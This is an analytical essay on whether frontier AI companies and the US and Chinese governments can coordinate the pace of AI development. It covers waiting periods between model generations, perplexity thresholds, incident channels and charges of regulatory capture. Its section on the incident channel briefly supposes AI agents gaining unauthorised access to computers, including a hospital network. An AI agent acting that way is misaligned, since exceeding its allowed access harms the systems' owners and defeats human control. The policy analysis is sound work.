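Developers may make their restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint because they want safety, or just as easily because they want to avoid it. In a trust dilemma, a developer should hold back only if it expects others to, so an honest developer would set the same condition as a cynical one. Altman and Brockman propose shared standards, which would keep cautious companies from falling behind careless ones.

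### Calls for joint restraint

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) requests American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. It does not yet ask any company to slow down. Employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

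Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, each company would give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

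On 30 November he set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to undergo tests and audits by the government or by outsiders it had approved, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Authorities could block the training or release of any model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

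Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, and said developers should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The same day, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a week earlier that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

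None of these statements commits the speaker's company to slow down, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model an actor that plans to race would make similar ones. Amodei argues that a company can influence others by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence in order to lead, which pushes others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

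### How a waiting period would limit the pace

Anthropic is already testing a weaker version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and the company itself decides which research belongs in each category.

The effect of such a rule depends on how long it takes to develop each generation of models. Suppose each generation takes six months and the wait is added to that. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. If AI did most of the work and shortened the cycle to one month, a 90-day wait would quadruple the length of the cycle.

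The rule therefore has the most effect if AI starts to build its successors very quickly. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A wait between model generations doesn't limit how large each step may be. A company could put more computing power into each generation, or use older models to do the preparatory work during the wait. Altman and Brockman propose thresholds that would limit capability itself. Rivals would have to agree on how to measure it, and the two suggest perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one-eighth, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Models must be compared on the same test text. One reason to use other tests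 alongside perplexity is that a model only slightly better at predicting text could still be much better at hacking.

### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September they set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Some people likened the channel to the red telephone of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

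In November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced an understanding on military AI, which he said was unrelated to the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump, under pressure over technology outages at home, announced "joint guardrails" the same day, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

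| Step | What it commits anyone to | What remains open | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Meeting to discuss risks and benefits | Any limit on development | Berkowitz |
| Incident channel (September) | Having a way to warn each other | Which incidents count and what a warning must contain | Berkowitz |
| White House accord with AI companies (September) | Voluntary "self-policing" | Enforcement | Ya Libnan |
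| American chip rule (November) | Licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Shipments by companies based in the United States, which are exempt | Head Topics |
| Military AI (November) | No major operation without human involvement | Which operations are major, and how to check | The Straits Times |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Nothing specific yet | Content, timing and application | KJZZ |

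Only the chip rule has the force of law, and it restrains a rival's development rather than America's own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding on military AI. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. This account is broader and less definite than Bessent's.

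Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared methods would help with any later agreement on the pace of development, since both sides would have to measure the same thing.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel can function, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. An AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country might meet that threshold.

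A working channel between governments could help them distinguish accidents from attacks. Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent in a hospital's network and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If the other side would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks, a warning lowers that figure to 14 percent, and the absence of one raises it to 73 percent. Once the channel exists, a government that doesn't know what its own companies' agents are doing could look hostile because it fails to send a warning, which makes domestic reporting more urgent than the channel itself.

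### Whether pacing protects the leaders

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that the rules impose fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb but small developers cannot. For example, spending $20 million a year on audits and evaluators would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, and half at one that brings in $40 million. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down.

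The timing of Amodei's second essay also invites suspicion, because a company with new shareholders has reason to want fewer competitors. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he published it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion.

Several details of the plan count against the charge. It applies to developers at or near the frontier, which would spare most of the small custom models that Sacks has in mind. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules. A company looking for protection would want a federal law to prevent both.

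The waiting period also burdens the leader most. It applies to models that greatly advance capabilities, so a follower whose model only matches existing ones might not need to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium has the same feature. But a start-up approaching the frontier would have to pay for audits just as it began to compete. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the audits than against the speed limit, and a subsidy or a fee that rises with revenue could address much of it.

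Exempting small developers also carries risks. Safety advocates point out that people can download small models and customise them in ways that leave few guardrails. If the rules did reduce the number of leading developers, the race would usually be safer according to Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Davidson and colleagues would worry about who held the remaining power.

### Whether pacing freezes an American lead

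Amodei says he wants to preserve the American lead. His plan combines talks with China and continued export controls, and he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the lead. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as asking China to accept staying behind in exchange for greater safety.

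Beijing rejects the chip controls but has not refused to discuss the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule, but that the Chinese statement after the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Xi and other Asian leaders at the Shenzhen summit stressed that countries should share AI fairly.

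One objection is that a slowdown confined to American companies would shrink their lead. If China is 9 months behind and keeps going, a two-month American delay narrows the gap by up to two months. Export controls are meant to offset this. They may also make a later pause easier to enforce, because in Gan's model a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up after cheating. But they also give China less reason to accept a pause.

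Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

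This disagreement is partly about how long safety research will take. If one or two extra years are enough, as Amodei hopes, a lead of 6 to 12 months provides a useful part of that time. If safety needs ten years, the same lead provides at most a tenth, and preserving the lead achieves little unless it helps bring about an agreement.

### Which regime fits

AI development is multipolar, and the leading companies' conduct is closest to racing with interruptions. They have paused some training runs and held back some models, but each company set its own conditions for doing so, and releases continued. Their leaders describe a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if the others did.

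Their statements can't confirm that description. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would also prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so its leaders would have reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. Their calls for such a law are mainly evidence against Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard case, in which both firms prefer to race. To tell the two dilemmas apart, one would have to see what a company does when it is confident its rivals are holding back.

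Events in September came close to testing whether companies respond to a rival's pause by slowing down or by taking advantage of it, but the results were unclear. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run after OpenAI paused, though Amodei attributes the delay to Anthropic's own standards. Google released four models after the pause but may have trained them earlier, so the releases don't show that it took advantage. Training schedules would be better evidence than release dates, but companies rarely publish them.

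Racing describes the United States and China better than coordination does, though they coordinate somewhat on accidents and military command. Neither government has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation". Trump also wants more data centres built in the United States and has threatened to penalise companies that build them abroad.

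However, Trump announced guardrails with Xi a day after that speech, and both governments now talk about keeping humans in control. Domestic politics could also change American policy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow. He argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model is in a similar position, and may race even when the leader would prefer to pause. But Roussel and colleagues measure the lead on a scale that includes luck and the gains from cutting corners, and nobody knows how many months of real progress correspond to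 a lead of 0.1 or 0.2.

Nobody has measured the winner's advantage either, although it separates the two dilemmas in most of the models. Anthropic's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, which may have little to do with what a government would gain from reaching superintelligence first. Nobody knows how long a company could race before rivals noticed, though embedded evaluators could shorten that time. OpenAI has started publishing how its models' perplexity changes over time, so outsiders can follow one company's capabilities on one scale. There is no comparable scale for safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends on the gap between capabilities and safety.
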